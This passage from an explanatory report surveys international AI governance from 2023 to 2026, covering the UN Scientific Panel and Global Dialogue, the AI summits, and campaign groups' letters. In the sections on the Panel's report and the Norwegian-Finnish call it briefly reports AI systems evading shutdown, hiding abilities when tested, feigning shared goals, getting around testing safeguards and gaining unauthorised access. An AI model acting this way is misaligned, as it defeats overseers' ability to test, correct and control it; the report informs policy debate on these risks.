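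The United States did not force a vote on the resolution itself in August 2025, though it was willing to do so on other matters. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that at the same meeting the United States requested a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against. Six months later, in February, it could oppose the appointments but not stop them, because the Assembly decides such matters by majority.

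Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. China urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The United Kingdom wanted the members to agree and publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreement.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Panel elected its co-chairs on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa said the members wrote it in about a month and a half, using figures through May. They reviewed published work and did no experiments of their own. The report cites more than 380 sources, including peer-reviewed articles, preprints and documents from AI companies.

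The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", saying that contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation to be included. This explanation is plausible for a group of 40, but readers cannot check it because the report does not show which findings members disputed.

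After eight general findings, the report goes through seven domains.

| Domain | Approximate pages | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | 4 | AI is moving from recognising patterns to acting on its own, and evaluation lags behind |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | 2 | Purpose-built systems bring measurable gains where infrastructure and training exist |
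| Economy | 1.5 | Productivity gains are not automatic, and it is unclear who will capture them |
| Security, systems and environment | 2.5 | AI is developing faster than governments and companies can reduce its risks |
| Human rights, information and democracy | 3 | Governments should look at how systems spread and target content, as well as at the content |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | 2.5 | AI favours English and the global North, and children face heightened risks |
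| Management, governance and reliability | 2.5 | Policy instruments are fragmented, and few measure their real effects |

The Panel's main concern about safeguards is that developers hold most of the information about their models' safety. Developers design most of the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Developers also set their own thresholds for restricting a dangerous model, with no external verification. Standard tests have become less informative, because models now get almost perfect scores on many of them and some may have memorised the answers during training. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so they could hide a dangerous ability. The Panel judged that developers have almost no ability to prevent misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

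The most detailed evidence on misuse concerns cyberattacks. In a two-page box, the Panel describes how Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and similar systems found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The Firefox browser received 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The same abilities help defenders find and repair flaws and help attackers exploit them. The box's sources include Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which illustrates the Panel's point about relying on companies for information.

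The Panel gives biology much less space, and lists the use of chemical and biological technologies by non-state actors among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. According to the studies it reviewed, AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered agents. But the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, "remain poorly understood".

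The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is more definite about loss of control. It finds "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and cites growing evidence that some already do. In laboratory tests, systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Existing oversight does not reliably detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. The Panel adds that using AI to write new AI software may speed up progress and make control harder. It says the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but does not estimate how likely these are or when they might happen. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, so it is stronger support for the claim that control is unreliable than for any particular forecast of disaster.

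By a rough count, safeguards, misuse and loss of control take up about a fifth of the 36 pages of main text, and economic, cultural and development questions about a third. The second share is larger because four of the eight general findings concern the concentration of AI, neglected languages, unequal capacity and the conditions for using AI well. This balance follows from the panel's mandate to assess "opportunities, risks and impacts", and from a membership drawn from countries where access to AI is often the more pressing concern.

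The Panel sometimes prescribed policy. It called a move from moderating content to regulating platform design "the most urgent governance shift required", and it wrote that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. It also called a permanent UN platform for talks between states, scientists and frontier developers "one promising option". Its planned thematic briefs include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The list is open-ended, but it does not include biological misuse or loss of control.

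### The first Global Dialogue

The resolution gives the Dialogue a broad purpose but limited means to pursue it. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York and always alongside another UN event. Governments have a high-level segment, and companies, researchers and civil society also take part. Two co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary, which states do not negotiate.

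Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first meeting, at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The preparations took six months and drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the United Nations (2026). The Panel presented its report on the opening day, and discussion followed in four thematic clusters.

*Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, an account from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, illustrates the range of topics discussed. In the cluster on opportunities and implications, Lacina Koné of Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development, said that people want better jobs, health and education rather than better AI. The cluster on AI divides covered investment, skills and the help that developing countries need to evaluate systems. Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research group in Goa, said that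 the lack of capacity for oversight was one of the least discussed divides.

Panellists in the cluster on safe, secure and trustworthy AI argued that safeguards must cover a system's whole life, not only its training. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, said that effective governance meant connecting different national approaches through shared standards, not making them uniform. The human rights cluster covered privacy, discrimination and unsafe AI companions for children, and participants called for "red lines", meaning uses that nobody should allow.

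Guterres told the meeting that his priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD. States adopted none of these as commitments, and the format included no text for them to adopt. The meeting allowed states to discuss AI and put their positions on record, and it gave the Panel an audience for its report. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, when the Panel will present its first full annual report.

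### Whether the two bodies only talk

Reporters raised this objection before the Dialogue had met. At the July launch, a correspondent for the Italian agency ANSA asked the co-chairs what would stop their warning from "becoming another unenforced framework". Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why they had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Both co-chairs answered that the Panel provides facts and leaves policy to governments. Ressa added that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva".

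The scientific panel passes its findings to the Dialogue, which cannot turn them into rules. The United Nations states that the Dialogue "is not a regulatory or enforcement body", and its co-chairs' summary does not commit any government to anything.

Supporters reply that states need a shared body of evidence before they can negotiate rules, which many of them lack. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are not engaged in major discussions on AI governance. Even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up. A government that cannot judge a company's safety claims is poorly placed to negotiate over them. The Panel gives every government the same assessment at the same time. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count* called the two bodies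 a "timely and substantive step", noting that consensus had become hard to find. There is a precedent in climate policy, where governments founded the IPCC in 1988 and signed a framework treaty four years later.

The Panel itself says that governments need evidence to act, but that by the time they have it they may have lost the chance to intervene. Companies also hold some of the most important evidence about frontier AI, and the Panel has no right to obtain it. A yearly summary can spread existing knowledge to governments that lack it, but it cannot supply results that developers have not published. The case for starting with evidence is therefore stronger for questions such as jobs or language coverage than for the dangerous capabilities of an unreleased model.

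States have left one way for these discussions to lead to negotiations. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue are to consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas", which will inform the coming review of the Global Digital Compact. At that review, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

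## AI summits and declarations by groups of willing states

Governments began discussing frontier AI at invitation-only meetings outside the UN almost two years before the General Assembly created its scientific panel in August 2025. The United Kingdom held the first, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in November 2023. The host of such a summit needs no mandate and can choose the guests and the subject, seat company executives beside ministers, and set a date only a few months away. This format suited the autumn of 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and most of the people able to test an advanced model worked for a handful of companies. But each new host can change the subject, and uninvited governments have no say in the result.

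### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wanted a summit on the worst dangers of the most advanced AI models, and he invited China over objections from his own party. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They could agree on such strong language partly because it required nothing of them. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, acknowledged at the summit that there was no consensus on how, when or even whether the risks would materialise, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. Governments also agreed to cooperate on the science, and the summit commissioned what became the International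 AI Safety Report.

The second summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific texts than the first. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks if nothing were done to reduce them. Their examples were a model that could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. China's government took part in the ministers' session but did not join their statement.

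The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, had a different purpose. Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi co-chaired the "AI Action Summit", and participants came from more than 100 countries. The closing text, which the Canadian Prime Minister's Office released as the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists six main priorities. Safety appears in one, which is to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The others concern access, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation.

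China and India signed the Paris declaration on AI, but counts of the signatories differ. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) gave 58, Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* gave 61, and Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* gave 62. At least part of the confusion comes from counting organizations as countries, since the list of 58 includes the EU and the African Union Commission.

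The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the summit's declaration. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that AI could bring a new industrial revolution, but not if governments stopped developers from taking risks, Aktuálně.cz reported. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, read this as possible evidence that Britain was defending what it had begun at Bletchley.

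India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and organised it around development. "Safe and trusted AI" was one of seven themes, and others included skills, inclusion and access to computing power. Macron began his speech with a Mumbai street vendor who could not open a bank account ten years earlier and now takes instant digital payments (Digital Watch, *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron*, 2026). More than 80 countries, this time including both the United States and China, endorsed the closing declaration, which relied on voluntary initiatives.

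| Summit | Host's main aim | Treatment of severe risk | Endorsed by | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Understanding the dangers of frontier AI | Possible catastrophic harm, with concern about cyber and biotechnology | 28 countries and the EU | None among the major AI powers |
| Seoul, 2024 | Turning concern into commitments | Work on thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | China |
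| Paris, 2025 | Public benefit, investment and sustainability | Safety within one of six priorities | 58 to 62, depending on the count | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Development and access | Safety as one of seven summit themes | More than 80 countries | None among the major AI powers |

### Whether safety lost ground

Many people who had welcomed Bletchley concluded that the summits had abandoned its focus on AI safety. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* described a pivot to "boosterism" and deep fractures in international governance. The AI investment plans announced in Paris fit this reading. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wanted to mobilise €200 billion, and Macron spoke of €109 billion for France. The lack of progress on risk thresholds is better evidence, because ministers in Seoul had set themselves the task of agreeing on them.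 Governments did not agree on common thresholds in Paris, and the leaders who returned to the idea in 2026 still did not define any.

The shift away from safety looks smaller when work outside the Paris summit's main sessions is included. RUSI's commentary on a "safety winter" pointed to progress in technical and governance research at the side events, and to promising risk-management procedures in the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. The government institutes that test models also kept working together, although several dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute the week of the summit.

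Part of the shift also came from who was invited. A meeting of 29 governments, many with AI companies or research institutes of their own, could spend two days on the dangers of frontier models. Once a host invited more than 100 countries, most of them neither built such models nor had much access to them, so it was reasonable for them to talk about access. The claim is therefore right about the summit declarations from 2023 to early 2026. It is weaker if it means that governments had stopped caring about the risks, and events later in 2026 count against that reading.

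### The G7's code and the Council of Europe's treaty

The Group of Seven (G7) wealthy democracies began the Hiroshima Process in May 2023, during Japan's presidency. That October they issued eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should check whether their models could help with chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or copy themselves, among other dangers. The code does not bind governments or companies, but since 2025 developers can choose to report on their practices through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which publishes their answers. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron urged members to work together on regulating advanced AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "international forum", according to an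 AP report published by WGAU, *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026).

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, went further and wrote a treaty. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. A state that ratifies it must ensure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. For other companies, each state chooses whether to apply the convention's duties directly or take other measures. National defence falls outside the convention, and states may exempt activities that protect national security. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. Canada followed in February 2025 after seeking the views of experts, Indigenous groups and the public, as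 BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* reported. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications to enter into force. It requires governments to manage AI's risks in general but sets no limits for frontier models, though it does at least show that a limited group of states can negotiate binding rules on AI.

### The Norwegian-Finnish call

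Severe risk became the main subject again on 21 September 2026, when Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The call says that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Its 22 first signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission, with both the president and prime minister signing for Finland. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues.

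The call makes three requests. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

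Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That revives an idea that Guterres's advisory body left out of its 2024 recommendations. But the leaders agreed only to explore it. They did not say where the thresholds should lie or whose law would make the testing mandatory. They also did not mention biology, although it was one of the two special concerns at Bletchley.

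Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Guterres welcomed the call the day it was launched. Some signatories were cautious about their own role. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney had spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, but when reporters asked his AI minister whether Canada was taking a leading role, the minister pointed to domestic legislation, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*.

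AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, made a different criticism. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that governments were losing control of companies, not of a technology. He said a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce European legislation and laws against hacking, and hold developers liable. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he believed the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour. This is a good argument for acting before a global agreement, but enforcement only helps governments whose courts can reach the companies. Kenya, for example, would still depend on decisions in Washington and Brussels.

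### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, Macron took a different approach by asking companies to sign alongside governments. On 9 November 2026, he chaired a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The roughly 50 participants, many of whom joined by video, included the leaders of eight other countries, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and representatives of the UN and the OECD. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, were among the executives who took part.

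ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives a detailed account of the commitments, based on a communiqué from the French presidency. They fall into three groups:

- **Evaluation.** Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for assessing frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and to loss of control. They will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
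- **Warning.** The signatories will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study a dedicated mechanism for cooperation. Governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts assess them, and have a means of shutting the models down. Policymakers will clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

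This text is more detailed than the Norwegian-Finnish one, and it covers biology again. The signatories intend to use an existing network of government testing institutes for the evaluations. That network grew out of an agreement at the Seoul summit, so governments still use something the earlier summit series produced, whatever happened to its declarations.

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed on the first day. All except France had already signed the Norwegian-Finnish call, so the new coalition initially added only one government. It mainly added companies. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the first ten, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere. Google and Meta did not sign, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted,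 and neither did the American and Chinese governments.

Some reports confused attending the meeting with signing the text. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* named Japan among the first endorsers, but dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* lists it only as a participant. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states might take different approaches to monitoring models. The British government's account, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), mentions its prime minister's offer of expertise from the AI Security Institute but not a signature. The list grew quickly. On 20 November Global Issues reported 17 states and 10 developers, and three days later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

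The Paris Call is voluntary, and the French communiqué contained no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the statement, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

### The Bridgetown summit

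The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety brought these efforts back towards the UN. Guterres co-hosted it with Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, on 23 November 2026, five weeks before his term ended. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said it would build on the momentum of the two calls.

Days beforehand, Global Issues reported that the organisers expected some 150 people in person or online, while Berliner Zeitung, citing advance information from the UN, reported more than 250. The expected guests included ministers from Norway and Finland, AI executives, heads of safety institutes and members of the Scientific Panel. The United States was to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts. Military AI was not on the agenda, as at the Global Dialogue.

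Mottley gave the summit a perspective largely missing from Bletchley, that of small states that buy AI systems they cannot inspect from companies they cannot regulate. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that, in an interview, she agreed that developers should be liable when their agents break into a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that Barbados needs a "kill switch" for shutting off a company's models in a crisis, and wanted this to be a condition of sale. Low-income countries also need outside help with computer security. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that they have six teams for responding to security incidents, while high-income countries have 500.

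With no negotiated text planned, the hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Although the title refers to safety, the main request reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) was for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that AI needs. Berliner Zeitung described the document as a political appeal that made no firm financial pledges and named no donors for the capacity-building fund Guterres had proposed.

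Guterres himself made the more ambitious request, calling on states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework and, according to Xinhua, to develop it within a year. As allAfrica reported, the framework would give countries common safety measures, testing methods and standards, and set minimum rules on transparency. It would also provide for independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help countries that could not apply it alone.

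Gill also wanted countries to learn from one another's serious incidents and near misses. In his opening remarks, reported by the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), he ruled out a single model for every country and asked for comparable assessments and common terminology. A ministry in Bridgetown could then understand the result of a safety test from London or Singapore. He saw the framework as something countries could use to build their own safety systems.

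Independent oversight is the hardest part because evaluators, like an AI agency's inspectors, would need the companies' consent, while governments can adopt common terms on their own. Guterres did not say who the evaluators would be or what would happen if a developer refused.

The framework had little support at first. Finland's communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Norwegian-Finnish call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*, but she was approving of the meeting more than committing to the proposal. Just after the summit, Berliner Zeitung considered it unclear who would formally back the appeal and found no evidence of commitments from the United States or China.

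### Speed against membership

The first argument for small groups is speed, and the dates support it. Macron discussed AI with leaders and executives at Évian in June 2026 and had a signed text in under five months. The UN committed to creating a scientific panel in September 2024, and the panel issued its first report 21 months later. A group of willing states can also proceed without a state that objects. If the governments that asked for an international institution in September had needed consensus at the UN, the United States could have blocked even that request.

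Small groups of states can also involve companies directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although their own government did not, which a General Assembly resolution could not have achieved. For commitments such as letting outside experts test a model, a company's consent may be more useful in the short run than its government's.

The objection to these smaller groups is that most countries are missing. The 32 states behind the Norwegian-Finnish call make up about one-sixth of the UN's membership. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. Countries left out would live with the effects of standards written by others and would have less reason to adopt them. The absence of the United States and China, which host most of the computing power, is an even bigger problem. Neither government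 could veto the smaller groups' texts, but both can still decline to carry them out.

Such declarations bind no one, but neither do the Global Dialogue or the Assembly's resolutions on AI, even though more states take part in them. In a video message to Bridgetown, Macron suggested addressing this by making agreement with the Paris Call's principles a condition of access to markets. The prospect of losing European customers might persuade companies to follow a declaration they would otherwise ignore. However, France could not impose that condition across Europe alone because the EU sets the rules of its single market, and dpa-AFX noted that no official EU representative appeared on the list of participants on 9 November.

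Britain will have a chance to try something in between when it takes over the presidency of the Group of 20 in 2027. Britain says AI will be at the top of the agenda. The group is small enough to meet around one table and includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa. It also works by consensus, so Britain would again need the United States and China to agree to any proposal.

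## How scientists, campaign groups and companies pressed for attention

Scientists, campaign groups and companies have no vote in the General Assembly and cannot block a consensus there, so to get a risk onto a multilateral agenda they have to persuade a government or the UN secretariat to take it up. States have invited them to do so, and in the Global Digital Compact called companies, researchers and civil society "essential" to its goals (Hale and Slaughter, 2024). Between 2020 and 2026, groups worried about advanced AI were quite successful at getting the subject discussed, but much less so at getting the rules they wanted.

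### How outsiders reach a negotiated text

Outsiders get the most direct access by sitting on advisory bodies. James Manyika of Google co-chaired Guterres's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which recommended the scientific panel and the dialogue. Its members, who served in a personal capacity, included executives from OpenAI and Microsoft. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, told the organisers of the Paris summit that its staff take part in the OECD's expert groups.

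Written submissions are open to far more people, so each one carries less weight. The first Global Dialogue drew more than 4,000 participants from 170 countries, as well as its 1,500 submissions (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). A submission probably has a better chance of influencing the outcome when it responds to a specific draft. In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a university research group, commented on the first full draft of the Scientific Panel's terms, which states were then negotiating. It recommended timing the Panel's annual report for the Dialogue and letting a separate advisory council review the report and add footnotes. States linked the report to the Dialogue, but the draft had already asked the Panel to present its findings there. They did not adopt the proposal for a council review.

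Private briefings are harder to follow. A small mission may have one diplomat covering several committees, who will welcome a clear explanation of a technical subject or a comparison of two drafts. An outside group can also suggest wording, which a delegation may then propose as its own, and the public record does not show who wrote it. Larger missions work with such groups more openly. A month after the Summit of the Future, Britain's UN mission co-sponsored two roundtables on putting the Declaration on Future Generations into practice, according to the Stimson Center's *Generating Impact with the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024). Civil society groups formed about 23 coalitions around the summit, with help from a UN conference, according to the Stimson Center's *Concept Note on the Pact Innovation Forum* (2025).

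Governments and foundations can also pay for staff. By funding a secretariat or a research post, they help decide which subjects have someone working on them full time, though they do not necessarily control what that person writes. Public letters cost much less. Their organisers need a short text, well-known signatories and press coverage, and hope that a minister or the Secretary-General will repeat the message.

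### Experts, campaigners and gatekeepers

The American political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term "epistemic community" in a 1992 article, *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*. He meant a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Governments turn to such experts when they face a technical problem they do not understand, and the experts' influence lasts if they gain positions inside governments and international bodies. AI researchers fit this description only partly. Governments are uncertain about AI, and Yoshua Bengio has led two international assessments, but researchers disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and what to do about it. The scientists who warned in 2024 against creating mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules,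 are arguably closer to Haas's model.

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink used the term "norm entrepreneurs" for people who try to change what states regard as acceptable conduct. Such people first persuade a few governments. If enough governments join, others follow to avoid standing apart, and eventually the norm becomes routine. Finnemore and Sikkink observed that this tipping point rarely comes before about a third of states have accepted the norm, and that some states matter more because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A third of the UN's membership is about 64 states. By November 2026, half that number had backed the Norwegian-Finnish call on frontier AI, but the United States and China had not.

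Charli Carpenter's *Lost Causes* (2014) argues that campaigners take up some causes and neglect equally serious ones in large part because of gatekeepers, the few well-connected organisations whose choices other groups follow. Gatekeepers consider a problem's merits, but also whether it fits their existing work and alliances. Autonomous weapons gained their backing in 2013, when Human Rights Watch and other established groups launched the Stop Killer Robots campaign. Campaigners on frontier AI largely bypassed the gatekeepers by building their own organisations, finding their own donors and taking their case directly to governments and the UN secretariat.

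### The Future of Life Institute and the Simon Institute

In 2020 Guterres published a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which included a plan for AI work. The Future of Life Institute's *Enhancing multilateral engagement in the governance of AI* says the UN invited the institute to "co-champion" this part of the roadmap. The other champions were the governments of Finland and France, UNESCO, the UN's data innovation office Global Pulse, and the office of a UN special adviser. Together, the champions recommended an advisory body on global AI cooperation.

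UN documents support part of this account. The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the roadmap, lists creating an advisory body among the next steps, and the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI traced its own origin to the roadmap. The institute therefore helped to promote an idea that Guterres later carried out. But it was one of six champions, and their stated purposes for the body were building capacity, making global discussions more inclusive and supporting the Sustainable Development Goals, not preventing a catastrophe. Guterres also waited until October 2023 to appoint the body, nearly a year after the release of ChatGPT. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was ready when the policy window opened, but the institute did not cause it to open.

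The Future of Life Institute kept contributing as states prepared the Global Digital Compact. Its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), addressed to Amandeep Singh Gill, described the institute as "the civil society champion for AI" in the roadmap, without mentioning the governments and UN offices that shared the work. The institute also organised an online consultation of 41 people from 25 non-profits, universities, companies and multilateral organisations, which produced joint recommendations. These look more representative than a single group's requests, although the institute had assembled the participants.

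The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a small non-profit founded in Geneva in 2021, works closer to diplomats. Around the Summit of the Future, it argued for stronger international work on AI and catastrophic risk. Its best-documented contribution is a 2023 study for the UN's disaster risk office, *Existential Risk and Rapid Technological Change*. The commission is evidence that a UN office valued the institute's analysis, but does not show that states did. The Pact's reference to "catastrophic and existential risks" matches the institute's concerns, but Guterres was already using similar language in 2021. States did much of their bargaining in closed consultations, and no public record appears to link the institute to a particular clause.

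### Public letters from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell signed it, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did, according to the guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. Executives could sign it more easily because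 it did not ask for any restriction on their companies.

The 2023 statement had the most clearly traceable effect of these letters. Within two weeks Guterres told reporters that AI's developers had declared it an existential threat comparable to nuclear war, which was somewhat stronger than what they had signed. Ursula von der Leyen quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament that September. Its contribution to the Bletchley summit is less certain, because Rishi Sunak had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street the week before the statement came out, so the British government was already hearing their concerns in private.

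Later letter-writers then used official texts to support their case. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies asked in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for the right to raise safety concerns without retaliation. They quoted the Bletchley Declaration's warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments had issued that warning after campaigners and company leaders helped bring the subject to their attention.

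#### The call for red lines

Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, at the General Assembly's meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary, according to the campaign's press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025). An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, confirms that she raised red lines in her speech. But she was an invited guest, and her speech did not commit states to discuss the proposal.

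The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable and enforceable prohibitions, but did not specify which ones. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, gives examples such as banning AI that can copy itself without human permission or help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The organisers, mainly the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, count more than 300 prominent individuals and 90 organisations among the supporters. The supporters include 11 former heads of state and ministers, senior Chinese academics, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the biologists Jennifer Doudna and George Church. Engineered pandemics come first in the call's list of dangers, so the campaign presented a biological risk to a UN audience as a consequence of AI.

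Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for his criticism of AI hype, signed the call although he could not fully endorse its claim that AI could "soon" far surpass human abilities. He explained in *AI red lines* that people had "let too much slide, and done too little to face the risks".

The organisers report on their website that they have reached diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries. They say the same six concerns, including loss of control and attacks with biological weapons, "surfaced independently" each time. The number of workshops is a plausible measure of activity, but the agreement among participants is weaker evidence, because the campaign organised the workshops and had published its own examples of red lines. The website's account of progress since the launch also cites support for binding rules from Pope Francis, who died five months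 before the launch.

The organisers hoped that states would endorse initial red lines in New Delhi, discuss them in an outcome document in Geneva, and start treaty negotiations by the end of 2026. By late November, states had not agreed on any red lines or opened negotiations, although Guterres and others had raised the idea in Geneva. The campaign may still have helped make "red lines" a familiar phrase at the UN.

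Ressa and Bengio had both signed the call before members of the Scientific Panel elected them co-chairs in March 2026. Their election fits Haas's point about experts gaining institutional positions, but it is not evidence that the campaign put them there. The Panel's mandate prevents its report from recommending a treaty on red lines.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding letter. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus that it was safe. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. None of the declarations that governments issued in 2026 included such a ban.

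#### "Pacing the Frontier"

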